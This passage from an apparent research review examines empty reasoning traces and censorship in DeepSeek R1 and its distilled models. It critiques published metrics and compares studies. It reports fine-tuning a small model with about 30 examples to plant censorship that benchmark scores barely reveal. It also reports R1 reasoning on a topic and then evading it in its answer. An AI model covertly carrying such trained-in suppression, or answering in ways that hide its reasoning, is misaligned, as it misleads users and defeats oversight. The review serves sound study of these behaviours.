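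A positive *D* means that "Sorry" is the more likely of the two, and a negative *D* means that "Okay" is. The researchers computed *D* for the same 100 questions after a normal trace and after an empty one, and divided the results:

*S* = *D*(empty trace) ÷ *D*(normal trace)

They report *S* = 3.43 ± 1.21. Because this is greater than 1, they conclude that an empty trace makes refusal more likely, even on harmless questions.

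That conclusion holds only if both differences are positive. Here are two invented cases with the same ratio:

| Case | *D*, normal trace | *D*, empty trace | *S* | "Sorry" relative to "Okay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 1 | 3.43 | 3.43 | Rises from 2.7 times as likely to 31 times |
| Both negative | −1 | −3.43 | 3.43 | Falls from 0.37 times as likely to 0.03 times |

In the second case, the empty trace makes "Sorry" less likely relative to "Okay", which is the opposite of what Rager and colleagues conclude. They don't report the signs of *D*, and the sign is hard to guess for harmless questions. "Sorry" might be the less likely word, which would make *D* negative, but "Okay" is also an unusual way to begin an answer after finished reasoning. Subtracting one value of *D* from the other would have avoided the problem.

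Another weakness is that Rager and colleagues measured "Sorry" as the first word, although the refusals they print begin with "I am sorry". They chose "Sorry" because a single token is easier to interpret.

Even if both differences were positive, the comparison would have two possible explanations. An empty trace might make "Sorry" more likely, or a normal trace might make it less likely, because a normal trace on a harmless question usually prepares an answer. Until someone publishes the signs of the differences, the ratio adds little to the result from the 100 questions.

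### Teaching a model to skip

Naseh and colleagues produced thought suppression in a model that didn't have it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, on 1,000 worked examples of reasoning, along with up to 30 of R1's censored responses about Taiwan, each with an empty trace followed by a standard statement.

After being trained with 30 added responses, the model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan (95.5%). Its scores on three mathematics and science benchmarks stayed close to those of a version trained without them, so the change would be hard to detect from those scores.

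In another test, the researchers added only 10 responses and varied what followed the empty trace. With the usual statements, the model censored 82% of the Taiwan questions. When they replaced every statement with the same refusal, the rate rose to 98.5%, perhaps because one fixed sentence is easier to memorise. The model could learn to follow an empty trace with either kind of response.

The empty traces also spread beyond politics. As the number of added responses grew, the model more often answered biology, chemistry and physics questions without writing a trace. These answers weren't refusals and weren't necessarily wrong. The model had evidently learned to leave the trace empty as a habit separate from censorship, much as other models did after fine-tuning on answers without reasoning.

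This is some of the best evidence that an empty trace and a refusal can be separated. But it comes from one small model and shows only that a few dozen examples can produce the pattern, not that DeepSeek trained R1 this way.

The stock statements don't depend on a reasoning format either. Naseh and colleagues gave the same 10,030 prompts to DeepSeek-V3, a chat model that contributed to R1's training. V3 answered 12.9% of them with a stock statement and refused 0.5%. The researchers point out that this is far below R1's rate, but they had selected prompts that R1 censored, which exaggerates the difference. V3's results suggest that R1 may have inherited some of its stock statements from a model that writes no traces.

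### Full reasoning and still no real answer

A model can also write a full trace about a political question and then refuse to answer or give an answer that avoids the subject.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for this in R1 through DeepSeek's own API in February and March 2025. They collected 646 topics from articles that had been censored in China and asked R1, in Mandarin, to comment on each. The results fell into three groups:

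| Output | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No trace and no answer | 12 | 1.9% |
| Trace on the topic, but none of the topic's keywords in the answer | 72 | 11.1% |
| At least one keyword in both the trace and the answer | 562 | 87.0% |

Four of the 12 empty outputs came with an error about risky content, which suggests a filter outside the model. The other eight were blank, and their cause is unclear.

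The 72 cases show that on-topic reasoning doesn't guarantee an on-topic answer. They were most common for legal institutions, politics and history, and more common for specific events than for general issues. None of 20 comparison topics unrelated to China had this problem, but this is limited evidence, because even if the true rate were 11%, a set of 20 would contain no cases about one time in ten.

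Keyword counts are also a crude way to find censorship. An answer scores zero if it is a refusal, changes the subject, or discusses the topic without using the keywords. So it isn't clear how many of the 72 answers were refusals.

Qiu and colleagues tried to measure subtler omissions by giving R1's traces to DeepSeek-V3 and comparing V3's answers with R1's own. R1's answers often lacked words such as "objective" and "transparency" that appeared in V3's. R1 writes its trace and answer in a single stream, although Qiu and colleagues describe it as passing the trace to a base model that writes the answer. V3 is a different model, so some of the missing words may only reflect V3's style.

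Naseh and colleagues also saw refusals after reasoning, but QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts. In one example about Tiananmen Square, its trace contained an account of the events of 1989, the conclusion that the model couldn't discuss sensitive Chinese politics, and a plan for how to say so. The final answer was a refusal. This is much closer to the refusals of harmful requests than to thought suppression, because the reason for declining appears in the trace.

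The six distilled R1 models tested produced a trace followed by a refusal or a stock statement on only 0.15% to 0.28% of the prompts. Some of these traces barely counted as reasoning. In one, the model only introduced itself as DeepSeek's assistant before refusing.

### Why the studies report such different rates

The studies disagree about how often the same models skip their reasoning. Cyberey and Evans found that three distilled models produced empty traces on 60% to 75% of sensitive prompts. For the same models, Naseh and colleagues found an empty trace with a censored answer on fewer than one prompt in a thousand.

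The results for the full R1 also conflict. Besides the prompts they had selected for censorship, Naseh and colleagues tested 30 new questions on each of 96 subjects, and R1 censored all 30 for 66 of the subjects. Yet Qiu and colleagues found on-topic reasoning in every output that wasn't blank. Language can't explain the conflict, because R1 censored 99.6% of the original prompts when Naseh and colleagues translated them into Chinese.

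*R1dacted* found high censorship rates in the full R1 and almost no censorship in the distilled models it tested. This contradicts Qiu and colleagues' suggestion that the paper found more censorship because it used distilled models.

A more likely explanation is how each test started the output. Cyberey and Evans used a template that supplied the opening marker and left the next token to the model, so the model could skip its reasoning. DeepSeek recommends a slightly longer opening to prevent this. If DeepSeek's own service used that opening, Qiu and colleagues would have seen a trace almost every time. The same difference could explain the distilled models' results, although the papers don't give enough detail to confirm it.

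Anyone measuring thought suppression therefore has to report the exact start of the output. A low rate of empty traces doesn't rule out censorship, because the restrictions may appear in the answer instead, as seems to have happened in some of the 72 cases.

The form of the request matters too. R1 showed no sign of censorship when Naseh and colleagues asked it to summarise or translate articles on sensitive subjects. When they translated the original questions, it censored 81% of the Korean versions and 61% of the Farsi ones. This pattern fits a learned response to certain kinds of question better than one general rule against these subjects, because under such a rule language and task should matter less.

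### Before or during the reasoning

For thought suppression, the outcome seems to be largely settled before the model writes any reasoning. Cyberey and Evans found that the first token after the opening marker indicates what will happen in the R1-derived models. A single line break leads to a normal trace, while a double line break leads to an immediate close. They turned this into a score:

suppression score = *p*(double line break) − *p*(single line break)

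A score of 1 means the model is certain to skip reasoning, and −1 means it is certain to reason. For example, if the probabilities of skipping and reasoning are 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 0.8.

They then examined the internal activity of the 7-billion-parameter model as it finished reading each prompt. One direction in that activity closely tracked the score. On average, the signal along this direction was strongest for sensitive prompts, followed by harmful and then harmless ones. Artificially strengthening the signal made the model more likely to skip, so the signal influences the behaviour.

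It is less clear at what point a model decides to refuse a harmful request. When a model weighs the request in its trace and then declines, the trace may show the decision being made, or it may only explain one that the model was already likely to reach. Cyberey and Evans found a similar internal signal for refusal at the end of the prompt in eight chat models that don't write traces. The correlation between this signal and the model's tendency to refuse ranged from 0.71 to 0.95, so an ordinary model's refusal can often be predicted before its first word. These results don't show whether the same is true of a reasoning model that goes on to write a long trace.

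The signals for refusal and for skipping also came from different models, so the results can't show whether a single model uses one internal signal for both or two separate signals.

Perplexity had retrained an R1-derived model to remove its political censorship, but Rager and colleagues found that the empty trace and the refusal seem to have returned together in a compressed version. They tested the model at its usual numerical precision and in a compressed 8-bit form, which stores parameters less exactly. The compressed version refused to discuss ten groups of subjects that the other version discussed. In the example they print, about Tiananmen Square, the compressed version left the trace empty and refused, while the other reasoned and answered. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had been serving the compressed version, and the company fixed the problem by April 2025.

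Such a small numerical change is unlikely to have created a new political restriction, so the retraining had probably weakened the old response without removing it. The example fits the idea that R1-derived models learned the empty trace and the stock refusal together, though it doesn't show that every refusal in the compressed version came with an empty trace.

Empty chains of thought are better explained by stock responses than by a single decision to refuse. This explains why thought suppression is concentrated on Chinese politics, why the models often give a statement instead of a refusal, and why the same models usually reason before they refuse harmful requests. It is still unclear whether an empty trace also makes a model more likely to refuse.

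All four studies tested models from early 2025 or before. They recorded whether a trace was present but did not compare the lengths of traces that led to refusals with those that led to answers. Empty traces are probably rarer in the May 2025 version of R1, which NVIDIA lists as needing no forced opening, though not necessarily on political subjects.

### Four outcomes compared

The table compares refusal and thought suppression with two failures described earlier. "No study found" marks questions that no study seems to have tested directly.

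| | Refusal | Thought suppression | Thinking-stopped failure | Cut-off at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Words of refusal** | Always, by definition | Sometimes: 2.7% of R1's censored responses, and 42–56% of empty traces on sensitive prompts in three distilled models | None, because the answer is empty | None if the output ends inside the trace |
| **State of the trace** | In distilled R1 models, usually full on harmful requests and usually empty on political ones | Empty | Nearly complete, and probably never closed | Unfinished, and sometimes repetitive |
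| **Dependence on subject** | Strong | Strong, mainly Chinese politics; language and type of task also matter | Seen on arithmetic and word problems; no study found on sensitive subjects | Depends on difficulty; no study found on sensitive subjects |
| **Effect of asking again** | No study found | Same question: no study found. New questions on the same subject usually gave the same result in R1 | Often fails again on the same input, but not always | May succeed if the next trace is shorter; a loop can fill the limit again |
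| **Likely cause** | Safety training or the developer's policy | Stock responses learned without reasoning | An end-of-sequence token inside the trace, though nobody has observed it directly | Slow or endless reasoning combined with a token limit |
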